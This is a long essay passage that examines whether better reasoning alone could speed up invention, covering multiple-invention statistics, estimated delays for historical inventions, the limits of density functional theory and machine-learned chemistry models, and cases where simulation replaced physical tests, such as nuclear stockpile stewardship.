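The mathematical results do count against the idea that people had already drawn most of the useful conclusions from existing knowledge. Mathematicians had looked for these proofs for decades, and AI found them without any new measurements. A better reasoner might similarly find overlooked designs where known laws and existing data are enough to determine them.

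But almost all the work in mathematics is thought, so *s* in Amdahl's law is close to 1. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes a passage giving Patel's estimate that an automated researcher could do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human. With thought at that speed, the ten-year project would still take 4.12 years. Solving the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't remove the physical work either. The equations describe the flow of fluids, and the prize problem is to determine whether their solutions always stay smooth. An engineer couldn't predict from that answer alone how burning fuel will behave in a rocket engine.

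A computer can also check a mathematical answer both reliably and quickly, whereas tests of physical technology are often only one or the other. A 600-hour lamp test gives a clear result but takes 25 days, and a drug trial can be just as clear but take years. Patel's argument applies most directly to machines that designers can test accurately on a computer, and least to those that need long physical tests.

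The Algorithmic Bridge's *You Won't Have Access to the AI Frontier for Much Longer* (2026) makes a similar comparison with the atomic bomb. Soviet spies obtained details of the American design before the first test in 1945, but the Soviet Union took four more years to explode its own bomb. Someone who obtains a mathematical proof can use it at once, whereas the Soviet Union first had to build reactors and produce plutonium.

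Robots could narrow this difference by taking over physical work. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives 2040 as his median date for full automation, but expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by 2027. Robots that work at human speed would let laboratories run more experiments in parallel and overnight, but the cells in those experiments would still grow at the same rate.

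## How soon inventions followed once they became possible

If missing prerequisites are the main limit on invention, most inventions should appear soon after their last prerequisite, often in several places at once. If human reasoning is the main limit, many should appear decades or centuries after they became possible. People have collected cases of simultaneous invention for about two hundred years, but attempts to measure the delays are much more recent.

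### Inventions made more than once

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both had designs for a telephone in 1876, and Bell beat Gray to the patent office by a few hours. This is the best-known case of multiple invention, in which two or more people or teams independently make the same thing. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists nearly 150 multiple inventions and discoveries. By 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton had collected more than 260.

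Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that such cases suggest discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. His 1961 paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, made the stronger claim that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, and that those made only once need a special explanation. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished. Others later made them again without knowing about his work.

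The stronger version is hard to refute. Once a discovery is widely known, nobody has a reason to make it again, so Merton could explain away any discovery made by only one person. He also noted that historians know who solved a problem but seldom how many people tried and failed, so they can't say how many people it takes to make a solution likely.

Merton also thought that other scientists would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of them. On this view, a much better reasoner, such as a superintelligence, would lead to discoveries being made sooner, as adding more ordinary researchers would.

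### From lists to rates

A list of 260 multiples doesn't show how common they are, because nobody knows how many discoveries the compilers looked through to find them. They would be more than half of 500 discoveries but a tiny fraction of a million. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews studies that counted both the multiples and the total:

| What the researchers counted | Share with more than one independent discoverer |
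|---|---|
| Research projects, from a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | 5.6%, probably an overestimate |
| US patent applications, from disputes decided in 1998–2014 | about 0.02% |

The survey figure is indirect. About 1.2% of the academics said somebody had already beaten them to the result of their current project, and Clancy doubled this, assuming they were halfway through. The patent figure comes from disputes under a former American rule that gave a patent to the first inventor, even if somebody else applied first. The patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who invented something first, compared with about 6.3 million successful applications.

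Clancy then asks what would have happened if the discoverer had never lived. If other people have a constant chance *p* of making the discovery in any year, then:

chance that nobody makes it in 20 years = (1 − *p*)²⁰

If *p* is 2 to 3%, the typical discovery has a 54 to 67% chance of staying unmade for two decades. If *p* is 10%, the chance is only 12%. Clancy suspects that important ideas are closer to 10%, because they attract more people. Papers on proteins that several teams had worked out independently received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. The ideas most likely to stay undiscovered are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people are looking for them.

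In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, took about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and looked for other people who had worked on each one. In 105 cases (55%), somebody else had at least described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked or had made a serious attempt. In 72 of those (38% of the total), more than one effort succeeded or came close. The share with any kind of multiple effort changed little over the period and differed little between electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions.

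Potter had to judge whether the efforts were independent, which was often difficult. Thomas Hancock, for example, seems to have started work on vulcanized rubber only after getting a sample of Charles Goodyear's. But the difference between Potter's rate and Clancy's is too large for a few wrong judgements to explain. Potter thinks much of the difference comes from his choice of famous inventions, which solved problems that many people cared about.

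Thinking of the invention was evidently not enough in the 33 cases where others had the idea or tried it but only one effort came close. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs applied for its own. Potter thinks Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have built a working one with the materials of the time.

Even a 38% rate of multiples is consistent with luck playing a large part. Suppose that 1,000 inventions are possible at some moment and that successful inventors are distributed among them at random, averaging 0.9 per invention. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of random events, gives 407 inventions with no inventor, 366 with one and 227 with two or more. Of the 593 that somebody makes, 38% are multiples, as in Potter's sample, but the other 407 remain uninvented, at least for the time being.

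Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, analysed more than 40 million journal articles and found that discoverers were spread much less evenly across problems than a Poisson distribution predicts. A few problems had very many discoverers, which agrees with Clancy's view that important ideas are safer than the rest. They treated papers as multiple discoveries if each had independently displaced the same earlier paper in later citations. This test is loose, because different inventions can displace the same predecessor, as gas lamps and light bulbs both displaced candles. The underlying measure is also fragile. According to *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), one missing citation can move a paper from one end of the scale to the other.

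Multiple invention is weaker evidence for the importance of prerequisites than it first appears, because an invention that several people make at about the same time may have been possible long before. Ogburn and Thomas listed five people who used or promoted ether as an anaesthetic between 1842 and 1846, but chemists had known how to make ether since the sixteenth century. Finding out whether inventions came promptly requires estimating when each one became possible.

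### Potter's estimates of the delay

Potter did this in a second study, published on Construction Physics in 2026. He had the AI model Claude estimate how much earlier people could have made each of 190 major inventions. He told it to assume a skilled team with five years and the science and technology of its day. The team could build and test successive versions but could not rely on any new science.

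Claude gave two dates for each of 166 inventions: an "earliest plausible" date, when such a team might first have succeeded, and a "straightforward" date, when the work would no longer have been especially hard. Of these inventions, 90% appeared within 50 years of the straightforward date, and more than half within about 10. Fewer, 64%, appeared within 50 years of the earliest plausible date, and thirty appeared more than a century after it.

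In Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time*, the economist Alex Tabarrok takes the study to mean that people usually invent useful technologies quite soon after they become possible. That is a fair reading of the straightforward dates. But the earliest plausible dates are more useful for judging what better reasoning could have gained, because exceptional designers are the most likely to succeed when an invention is only just possible. By those dates, more than a third of the inventions were over 50 years late.

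Technology held inventions back more often than science did, which supports the view that tools matter more. Of the thirty inventions that appeared more than a century after they became possible, 29 date from before 1900. Inventors may have become quicker to exploit new possibilities as their numbers, education and funding grew. But long gaps also became rarer partly because many twentieth-century inventions used components that were themselves new. For example, no twentieth-century device that needed a vacuum tube could have been a hundred years late, because the first tube amplifier dates from 1907.

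The dates are an AI model's judgements, and no experiment can check them. Claude learned history from books that explain why inventions arrived when they did, which may have biased its estimates towards the real dates. Tabarrok notes that Potter put the full prompt and every answer online, so historians can at least examine the reasoning case by case.

The choice of inventions also makes the delays look shorter than they were, because the list includes only things that people eventually made. If a useful machine has been possible since 1850 and nobody has thought of it yet, its delay is longer than most of those Potter measured, but it can't appear in the results. On the other hand, a team that Claude imagines building a stethoscope already has that goal. Real inventors also had to think of the goal, so some of the measured delay is time they spent without knowing there was anything to build.

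### The airplane and the turbojet

Powered flight wasn't possible until engines became powerful enough for their weight. Tabarrok dates this to about 1880, which makes the late 1880s the earliest feasible time for the airplane.

The Wrights' 1903 airplane weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot, including a 12-horsepower engine of roughly 180 pounds. An engine four times as heavy for the same power would have brought the total to about 1,290 pounds. For wings of a given size and shape, the power needed to stay up rises with the weight to the power of 1.5, so the heavier airplane would have needed more than twice the power. A bigger engine of the same type would have added still more weight.

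If Tabarrok's dates are right, a much better designer working with the same engines could have flown about 15 years before the Wrights. People in those years mostly lacked knowledge of wings, propellers and control, and the Wrights gathered much of it with a wooden wind tunnel that somebody could have built in the 1880s. So better reasoning could have helped, but only after the engine existed.

A turbojet compresses air, burns fuel in it and passes the hot gas through a turbine, which drives the compressor. The gas that leaves the turbine produces the thrust. The engine can run only if the turbine supplies more power than the compressor takes:

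power to spare = ideal turbine power × turbine efficiency − ideal compressor power ÷ compressor efficiency

Take an engine that compresses air to four times its original pressure and heats it to about 780°C. If a perfect compressor would need 100 units of power, a perfect turbine would supply about 245. The result for real machines depends heavily on their efficiency:

| Efficiency of both parts | Turbine supplies | Compressor needs | Power to spare |
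|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 147 | 167 | −20 |
| 70% | 172 | 143 | 29 |
| 80% | 196 | 125 | 71 |

A turbojet whose compressor and turbine are 60% efficient can't keep itself turning. At 70% it can, but if the gas has to be 250 degrees cooler to avoid damaging the turbine, the turbine supplies only 131 units, too few to drive the compressor. A turbojet therefore needed efficient compressors and turbines as well as metals that stayed strong when very hot.

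The French engineer Maxime Guillaume patented the basic arrangement of the turbojet in 1921, long before anyone could make it work. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany independently built working turbojets in the late 1930s. Engineers needed metallurgists to develop better metals, but compressors were also inefficient partly because engineers didn't understand the airflow inside them. In 1926 the British engineer Alan Griffith showed that air was stalling over poorly shaped blades, which somebody could have worked out earlier from what was already known about wings.

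In *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, Jason Crawford, who writes the blog The Roots of Progress, looks for three kinds of evidence that an invention had to wait for a particular prerequisite: a strong motive, several earlier attempts, and a new component that made a large, measurable difference. His best example is the ENIAC, the electronic computer completed in 1945. It used vacuum tubes where the earlier Harvard Mark I used magnetic relays, and it multiplied over 2,000 times faster. Crawford is confident that nobody could have built such a computer before the tube amplifier of 1907. He is less sure why it took another 38 years. The tubes may have been too unreliable, or it may just be that nobody had the key insight.

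### Kay's shuttle and other late inventions

For thousands of years, weavers passed a shuttle by hand from one side of the loom to the other, drawing a thread under and over the threads stretched along it. In 1733 John Kay put a wooden box at each side to catch the shuttle and attached a string that jerked it across. This "flying shuttle" made weaving much faster. In *Is innovation in human nature?*, Anton Howes argues that Kay added only wood and string, used no new science and had no unusual incentive. Wool had been England's main industry since the Middle Ages, so the benefit should have been obvious to many people.

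Howes, a historian of invention, concludes that it hadn't occurred to the weavers to improve the loom. He thinks people learn the habit of looking for improvements from other innovators, and that most weavers never met one. He compares the weavers to guests at a conference where the name tags kept flipping over. Everyone had a pen and a reason to write their name on the back, but only one person out of hundreds did.

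Crawford warns that an invention can look late because nobody has examined one of its parts. He described the earliest forerunner of the bicycle as made of wood and iron, but a reader pointed out that it reportedly had brass bearings, which were much newer. By one estimate, Watt's engine had a quarter of a million times the torque of Hero's engine, a steam-driven spinning ball from antiquity that can look like a missed chance to industrialize. The Roots of Progress also gives the example of the wheel, which may have had to wait for metal tools that could shape a smooth axle.

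The shuttle passes this test fairly well. According to the encyclopedia article *Flying shuttle*, later shuttles had metal-capped ends and usually rollers, but a medieval smith could probably have made both. Howes's explanation is less certain. He mentions that the shuttle was technically illegal because it saved labour, and that competitors copied it without paying. So earlier weavers may have had the same idea and seen no profit in it, or used it quietly and left no record.

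Crawford finds a long delay most surprising when an invention would obviously have helped a major industry, so he thinks the flying shuttle and the cotton gin are more surprising cases than the wheeled suitcase. He treats invention as a matter of chance, more likely when more people have the education, money and motive to try. On this model, delays of a decade after a new technology, or two or three decades after a scientific discovery, are normal.

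From Potter's results, Tabarrok picks out the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete as the inventions that came longest after they became possible, followed by the Jacquard loom and canning. He asks whether they have anything in common but doesn't answer. Several needed only simple materials and worked before anyone understood why. René Laennec's first stethoscope, in 1816, was a rolled-up sheet of paper. Nicolas Appert preserved food by heating it in sealed containers half a century before Louis Pasteur explained how microbes spoil it. In such cases people had no theoretical reason to look, and the discovery depended on somebody trying something odd. A better reasoner might have tried it sooner, though perhaps by running more experiments.

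### How small delays add up

For most of the inventions in Potter's study, a very clever person with the tools of the day could have made them at most a few decades earlier, and often much less. That counts against the idea that history is full of machines that someone intelligent enough could have built centuries earlier, though the thirty longest gaps show that there were some.

But the delays can accumulate. If ten technologies each need the one before, and work on each starts ten years after it becomes possible and takes five years, the last one arrives after 150 years. Without the waiting, it would arrive after 50. Potter's method would find ten unremarkable delays of ten years each, because it takes the tools available at each date as given. It can't show what would have happened if somebody had built the light engine twenty years sooner and then started on the airplane at once. Real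 chains overlap, and some of the waiting is for money or customers, so the time saved would probably be smaller than in this example.

A reasoner far above the human level might also have worked out new science, which Claude's imaginary team was not allowed to do. The AI proofs of 2026 showed how much mathematicians had overlooked, and Clancy gives an older example. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in the United States who might know the answer. When the Cold War ended, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

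Lilienfeld's transistor is a harder test for such a reasoner. Lilienfeld had already filed for a patent on the idea by 1926, so thinking of it again that year would not have helped. The reasoner would have had to find out what was wrong with the materials and then make better ones, starting with the furnaces and measuring instruments of 1926.

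## How much can be calculated from known physics

In 1926, the year Lilienfeld filed his patent, the Austrian physicist Erwin Schrödinger published an equation for how electrons behave in atoms, molecules and solids. In principle, it determines how well a material conducts electricity, how strong it is and how it reacts with other substances. Paul Dirac, another founder of quantum mechanics, wrote in 1929 that physicists now knew the laws behind all of chemistry, and that the only difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve. A first-principles calculation predicts a system's properties from such laws, without fitting to measurements of that system. If these calculations were accurate and fast enough, they could replace many of the tests that inventors have relied on.

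### Why the exact equation is unmanageable

Schrödinger's equation describes electrons by a wavefunction, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons at once. Because electrons repel one another, nobody can get the exact answer by working out each electron separately. Suppose a computer stores the wavefunction on a coarse grid, with 10 points in each of the three directions of space. One electron then has 1,000 possible positions, and for *N* electrons:

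numbers to store = 1,000ᴺ

| System | Electrons | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen atom | 1 | 1,000 |
| Helium atom | 2 | 1 million |
| Water molecule | 10 | 10³⁰ |
| One sodium and one chlorine atom, as in salt | 28 | 10⁸⁴ |

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Electrons are interchangeable, so many of the numbers needed to describe them repeat, but salt still requires about 10⁶² numbers without the repeats. A computer with a thousand times as much memory could handle only about one more electron.

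### Density functional theory

Physicists avoid this problem with approximations, and the most used is density functional theory (DFT). In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the lowest energy of a group of electrons depends only on their density, which is the average number of electrons around each point in space. On the same grid, the density takes 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. The lowest energy is then:

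lowest energy = the smallest possible value of (energy from the pull of the nuclei + *F*)

Here *F* is the universal functional, a rule that turns any density into an energy and is the same for every molecule and material. Nobody knows a practical formula for it. In 1965 Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham showed how to calculate most of it by imagining electrons that don't repel one another. The small remainder, the exchange-correlation functional, has to be approximated. A calculation goes like this:

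1. Guess the density.
2. Work out the average field that this density and the nuclei would produce, including the approximate exchange-correlation part.
3. Solve Schrödinger's equation for one electron at a time in that field.
4. Add up the electrons to get a new density, and repeat from step 2 until the density stops changing.

The computation in density functional theory grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, far slower than exponential growth, but the method sacrifices accuracy. Luise, Huang and colleagues write in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (2025) that users must choose from hundreds of approximate functionals, none accurate enough to predict experiments reliably across chemistry. Reliable prediction would usually require errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol), a standard known as chemical accuracy.

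The speed of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier that the molecules have to cross, so a small error in the calculated barrier causes a large error in the predicted speed. At room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol changes the predicted speed by a factor of about 5, and an error of 3 kcal/mol changes it by a factor of about 160. For comparison, breaking a typical bond between two carbon atoms takes more than 80 kcal/mol.

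### titotal's band gap argument

In 2023 the physicist titotal argued that an AI could know every relevant law and still be unable to use them in practice. titotal's example was the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. titotal asked how long it would take to calculate the band gap of any new material to within 1%.

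The post compared a simple version of DFT, whose cost grows as *N*³, with a more accurate method called GW, whose cost grows as *N*⁴. Suppose that for 100 electrons the first takes 1 minute on a 128-core computer and the second takes 100 minutes:

| Electrons | Simple DFT (*N*³) | GW (*N*⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 17 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

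With ten times the computing power, simple DFT can handle only about 2.2 times as many electrons in the same time, and GW only about 1.8 times as many.

The post's accuracy figures came from a 2006 paper. Simple DFT often gave half the true band gap or less, and the best form of GW was still off by 7 to 11% for some simple materials. titotal concluded that the methods of 2023 could not guarantee 1% accuracy, however much time was allowed.

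In *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (2025), Großmann, Thieme and colleagues compared calculated band gaps with experiment for 94 materials. The most popular of the advanced DFT functionals was off by 0.82 electronvolts on average, and the best form of GW by about 0.3. For comparison, silicon's band gap is 1.1 electronvolts. Part of the remaining error may lie in the experiments, because the best calculations were accurate enough to identify some doubtful measurements. The most demanding versions of GW took so much computation that the team limited them to crystals with at most six atoms in their repeating unit, and the best one still produced results for only 101 of 171 materials.

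The 1% target therefore remained well out of reach for an arbitrary material. titotal also asked how anyone could be sure that a superintelligence would find much better approximations. Protein structure prediction is an encouraging precedent, but success there doesn't guarantee success here. Recent work on DFT is more direct evidence on this question.

### Models that learn from calculations

Luise and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, trained a neural network called Skala to serve as the exchange-correlation functional. They used about 400,000 energy differences, mostly from calculations that are far more accurate than DFT but require far more computation. On a standard collection of 55 test sets covering molecules and their reactions, Skala's weighted average error was 2.8 kcal/mol, compared with 5.56 for the best earlier functional with similar scaling and 3.23 for the best of the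 widely used "hybrid" functionals, which require more computation. For the energy needed to separate small molecules into atoms, Skala reached chemical accuracy in the 183 cases out of 200 that resembled its training data.

Skala halved the error without making computing time grow faster with system size, so human theorists had not found the most accurate approximation for that amount of computation. This supports the view that better reasoning can replace some experiments. titotal had written that better exchange-correlation functionals might improve accuracy. But Skala depended on a large supply of computationally demanding calculations, and it improved as Luise and colleagues added more varied ones.

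Skala's accuracy carried over only partly to solids. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K* (Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues, 2026) applied the functional to crystals, although it had been trained only on molecules and single atoms. For 13 forms of ice, its energies differed from those of a more accurate method by about 0.3 kcal/mol on average. Its band gaps for 15 materials were off by 0.43 electronvolts, about as accurate as those of common hybrid functionals. But it consistently placed atoms too close together in a test set of crystals.

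Other models skip the electrons. They are trained on many DFT results to predict the energy and the force on each atom from the atoms' positions. Their speed makes them useful for simulating motion, because a simulation has to advance in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second. Simulating a millionth of a second takes a billion steps. At one minute per step, that would take 1,900 years, but a model that needed a millisecond per step would finish in 12 days.

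The largest collection of training data for molecules is Meta's OMol25, which Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models*. It contains more than 140 million DFT calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms, and took 6.6 billion hours of processor time. Meta also trained the UMA family of models on OMol25 and four other datasets, which together contain about half a billion structures (*A New Paradigm for Computational Chemistry*, 2026). The first UMA models used an early release of OMol25 with 75 million calculations (*UMA*, 2025).

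One of the later versions, UMA-S-1.2, differed from DFT by 1.07 kcal/mol on average for molecules whose chemical formulas were not in the training data. Its error was much larger when comparing different arrangements of electrons around the same atoms, at about 4 kcal/mol for adding or removing an electron and 5.7 for changing how the electrons' spins line up. *DPA4* (2026) describes a model with 25 million parameters that came closer to DFT on a similar set of new formulas than a UMA model with 1.4 billion parameters. However, the UMA model uses only 50 million of its parameters at a time.

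These errors are relative to DFT, which has errors of its own. OMol25 used the same hybrid functional that scored 3.23 kcal/mol in the comparison with Skala. A model that reproduced OMol25 perfectly would have the same errors as that functional. It would be much faster than DFT but no more accurate, which is how titotal described most uses of machine learning in the field in 2023.

### How hard the general problem is

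No approximation is likely to be both fast and accurate for every possible material. *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory* (Schuch and Verstraete, 2007) proved that calculating the universal functional accurately is at least as hard as any problem in the class QMA. A quantum computer can quickly check a proposed solution to a QMA problem, but computer scientists believe it can't always find one quickly. QMA includes NP, its better-known counterpart for ordinary computers.

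The proof starts from a problem about magnetic spins on a grid, which earlier work had shown to be as hard as any problem in QMA. Schuch and Verstraete converted it into a problem about electrons hopping between the points of a grid, with a separate magnetic field at each point. The fields encode the spin problem, and the electrons' lowest energy gives its answer. Anyone who could calculate the universal functional quickly and accurately could use DFT to find that energy, and so solve every problem in QMA.

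O'Gorman, Irani and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete*, proved a similar result without the magnetic fields, for calculations that build the wavefunction from a fixed set of single-electron functions. Whitfield, Schuch and Verstraete (2013), in *The computational complexity of density functional theory*, showed that even with an approximate functional, DFT can be as hard as the hardest problems in NP.

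If computer scientists are right about these classes, even a superintelligence could not calculate every material's properties efficiently. But the proofs concern the worst cases, which a designer can avoid by choosing stiff structures made of well-studied elements and rejecting any design that is hard to predict. Supporters of molecular nanotechnology make this argument for diamond-like parts. Similarly, programmers routinely write programs that are certain to stop, even though no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

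The designer may also not need such an exact answer, since Schuch and Verstraete point out that much lower accuracy is usually enough in practice. The hardest cases to calculate are probably strange materials. A quantum computer could efficiently simulate a material as it cools. If the simulation could not reach the lowest energy in a reasonable time, the material would not reach it either, and an engineer would have little use for knowing that energy.

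Real molecules seem easier to calculate than the worst case. In *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) found no sign that the computation needed by the best conventional methods grows exponentially in the examples they studied. Electrons mostly affect their neighbours, and a method that uses this could handle chains of 20 to 120 carbon atoms with an amount of computation almost proportional to their length. Lee and colleagues add that growth can be slower than exponential and still make a calculation impractical, as in titotal's 19,000-year example. They conclude that quantum computers might speed up such calculations, but that nobody should count on an exponential gain.

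Some technologies need materials whose properties are hard to calculate. Many catalysts, for example, contain metals whose electrons have many possible arrangements with nearly the same energy. One such catalyst is the FeMo-cofactor, a cluster of iron, molybdenum, sulfur and carbon in the enzyme that bacteria use to make ammonia. Some researchers had suggested that it was too complex for conventional computers, and one earlier calculation on a standard model of it had an estimated error of 63 kcal/mol.

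Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, reduced the uncertainty in the model's energy to about 1 kcal/mol. They realized that the main difficulty was choosing among many fairly simple arrangements of electrons; even a simplified count gives 78,750 of them. They ran hundreds of less demanding calculations to produce a shortlist, then used the most demanding methods only on the best candidates. The result shows that a good idea can make a seemingly impossible calculation practical. But the model covers only the cofactor's resting state and leaves out much of the surrounding enzyme, so it doesn't explain how the enzyme makes ammonia.

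### What faster computers cannot provide

Even an exact solution of Schrödinger's equation would describe only the atoms entered into the calculation, and nobody has a complete list of the atoms in a real block of material. At room temperature, a cubic centimetre of pure silicon has 5 × 10²² atoms and about 10¹⁰ electrons free to carry current. Replacing one silicon atom in a billion with phosphorus raises the number of free electrons to about 5 × 10¹³, so an exact calculation for pure silicon would underestimate that number by a factor of about 5,000.

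Mittasch's search for an ammonia catalyst depended on the same kind of detail. The Swedish magnetite worked because of its impurities, which a calculation for pure iron oxide would have missed. Engineers can measure the impurities or purify the material, but both require instruments that may not be available yet. Calculation can help by estimating how pure the material has to be for a design to work.

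Chaotic systems are hard to predict because their exact starting position is unknown. Small errors in that position grow exponentially, so measuring it more precisely extends the forecast very little. Suppose that each collision on a billiard table multiplies the error in a ball's position by ten. A player who knows the starting position to within a micrometre can predict the ball's position to within a centimetre for four collisions, during which the error grows 10,000-fold. Measuring the start a thousand times more accurately adds only three more collisions. Predicting 20 collisions would require knowing the start to within 10⁻²² metres, about a ten-millionth of the width of a proton. A faster computer would not help, because the limit comes from the measurement.

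Chaos mostly affects predictions of individual paths. Molecules in a gas collide chaotically, but physicists can still predict the gas's pressure very accurately because pressure is an average over an enormous number of collisions. Machines can also use new measurements to correct errors as they go. A robot that measured the ball's position after every collision would only have to predict one collision at a time.

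### Designing with imperfect calculations

Designers rarely need to calculate the behavior of a whole machine from its electrons. A circuit designer looks up the resistance of each resistor and ignores the atoms inside it. Designers can also treat very small parts as simple units if the properties of those parts are well known.

titotal's own figures show how much this could save. A GW calculation on 10,000 electrons would take 19,000 years, but 100 separate pieces with 100 electrons each would take a week in total. To check how the pieces affect each other, the designer could also calculate every neighbouring pair. If each piece has six neighbours, that makes 300 pairs of 200 electrons, and they would take another 11 months on one computer, or just over a day on 300.

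The shortcut of calculating a system piece by piece works if the pieces affect only their neighbours. It is less reliable for metals, whose electrons spread through the whole material, and for electric charges, which act over long distances. It also can't reveal faults that appear only when many pieces interact. If the figures for each piece come from measurements, somebody has to make and test the pieces first.

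Researchers can also use slow, accurate methods to check fast ones. They might run a fast model on 10,000 designs and an accurate method on 50 of them, to see how large the fast model's errors are and whether they all go in the same direction. The check is reliable only for designs similar to those 50. For example, tests on molecules did not reveal that Skala would put the atoms in crystals too close together.

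A calculation used for screening only has to put candidates in roughly the right order. titotal accepts this and describes screening as one of the main uses of such calculations. If each of three increasingly accurate methods discards 90% of the candidates, a team that starts with 10,000 has to make and test only 10. An error that affects every candidate equally, such as halving every band gap, doesn't change their order.

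Errors that vary from one candidate to the next are more of a problem. If they are independent and typically about 3 kcal/mol, a calculation will put two candidates in the wrong order about 1% of the time when their energies differ by 10 kcal/mol, but 41% of the time when they differ by 1. Screening is therefore good at eliminating bad candidates and much worse at choosing between good ones. According to Luise and colleagues, screening with current functionals often sends too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large fraction fail.

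## Where simulation has replaced physical tests

Screening leaves some candidates to make and test, but in a few fields computer models have replaced physical tests that people once thought necessary. Four well-documented cases are nuclear weapons, airliners, laser fusion and proteins, though the models worked better in some than in others.

### Nuclear weapons without explosions

Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl write in *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (2016) that the United States exploded about one nuclear device a week at the height of the Cold War. Since testing stopped in 1992, the weapons laboratories have assessed each year whether existing warheads would still work, under a programme called stockpile stewardship. President Trump ordered a return to testing in October 2025, but by March 2026 the government had not decided what a test programme would look like, according to Newsmax's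 *State Dept* (2026).

Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, outlined the method in Physics Today's *Program to characterize US nuclear stockpile declared a success*. Researchers divide a nuclear explosion into its component processes and measure each one separately to check its computer model. They then combine the models into a simulation of the whole explosion and compare its results with those of past nuclear tests.

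Many of the component experiments come close to a real explosion. At Los Alamos, a powerful X-ray machine takes pictures of full-sized implosions with another metal in place of the plutonium. In Nevada, researchers implode real plutonium, but too little of it to sustain a chain reaction.

Other experiments study how plutonium ages. It slowly decays and leaves helium behind, and many experts expected the helium to collect in voids that would weaken the metal. To avoid waiting decades, researchers added a faster-decaying form of plutonium to fresh samples. They also examined metal from old weapons. They found bubbles but no voids, and in 2006 the laboratories estimated that the plutonium cores of most weapon types would last at least 85 years. Reis and colleagues caution that nobody has complete data on how aged plutonium behaves when explosives compress it.

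The old nuclear tests are as important as the new experiments. George Miller, a former director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, designed weapons in the 1970s. In *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (Miller, 2025), he recalls that designers then had to adjust their codes to fit individual tests, sometimes differently for two tests of the same family of designs. Today's codes run on computers ten million times as powerful and can match the test results for whole categories of warhead, often without significant adjustment, but they still can't match the entire test record with a single approach.

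Researchers also learned more from existing data. From the 1960s on, simulations of past tests seemed to show energy disappearing, which is impossible. The laboratories solved the puzzle by improving the theory and the codes and by running new experiments that produced no nuclear explosion.

Designers are much less confident about warheads that differ greatly from tested ones. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) warns that the codes still rely heavily on calibration against past tests and can't reliably predict how a weapon would behave in conditions those tests did not cover. Calibration can hide errors that cancel out, such as too high a pressure in one stage and too much resistance in the next. In a different design, those errors may add up.

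A small error in modeling the early stages of a nuclear explosion can also greatly change the predicted yield, because each kilogram of plutonium that splits completely releases about 20 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. Even the ordinary explosive that starts the process is hard to model. In gases, the simplest theory of detonation often predicts the speed to within 1 or 2%, but it gets the pressure wrong by 10 to 15%. Weapons use solid explosives, which are even harder to model because instruments can't show what happens inside them.

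Miller accepts the limit and considers the approach valid as long as changes stay close to the tested designs and leave a wide margin against failure. He was replying to Mark Schneider, who wants testing to resume and compares stewardship to putting a new aircraft into service without flying it. Miller argues that there were never enough tests to certify a weapon on their own, and that hardly any stockpiled weapon was tested in the form in which it would be used. An explosion also reveals little about what happens inside the device. Miller helped to plan the programme he defends, but he also told Congress in 1992 that the laboratories were not ready for much tighter limits on testing.

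No one has checked the experts' confidence against a test explosion since 1992. Their claim is fairly modest, though, since most of the weapons are refurbished versions of ones that worked.

### Wings that Boeing did not have to build

Aircraft provide better evidence, because engineers eventually fly them and can check the predictions. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) divides the air around an aircraft into millions of small cells and calculates how mass, momentum and energy pass between them. Calculating the smallest eddies would take too much computing power, so engineers represent them with a turbulence model, whose constants come from measurements of simpler flows.

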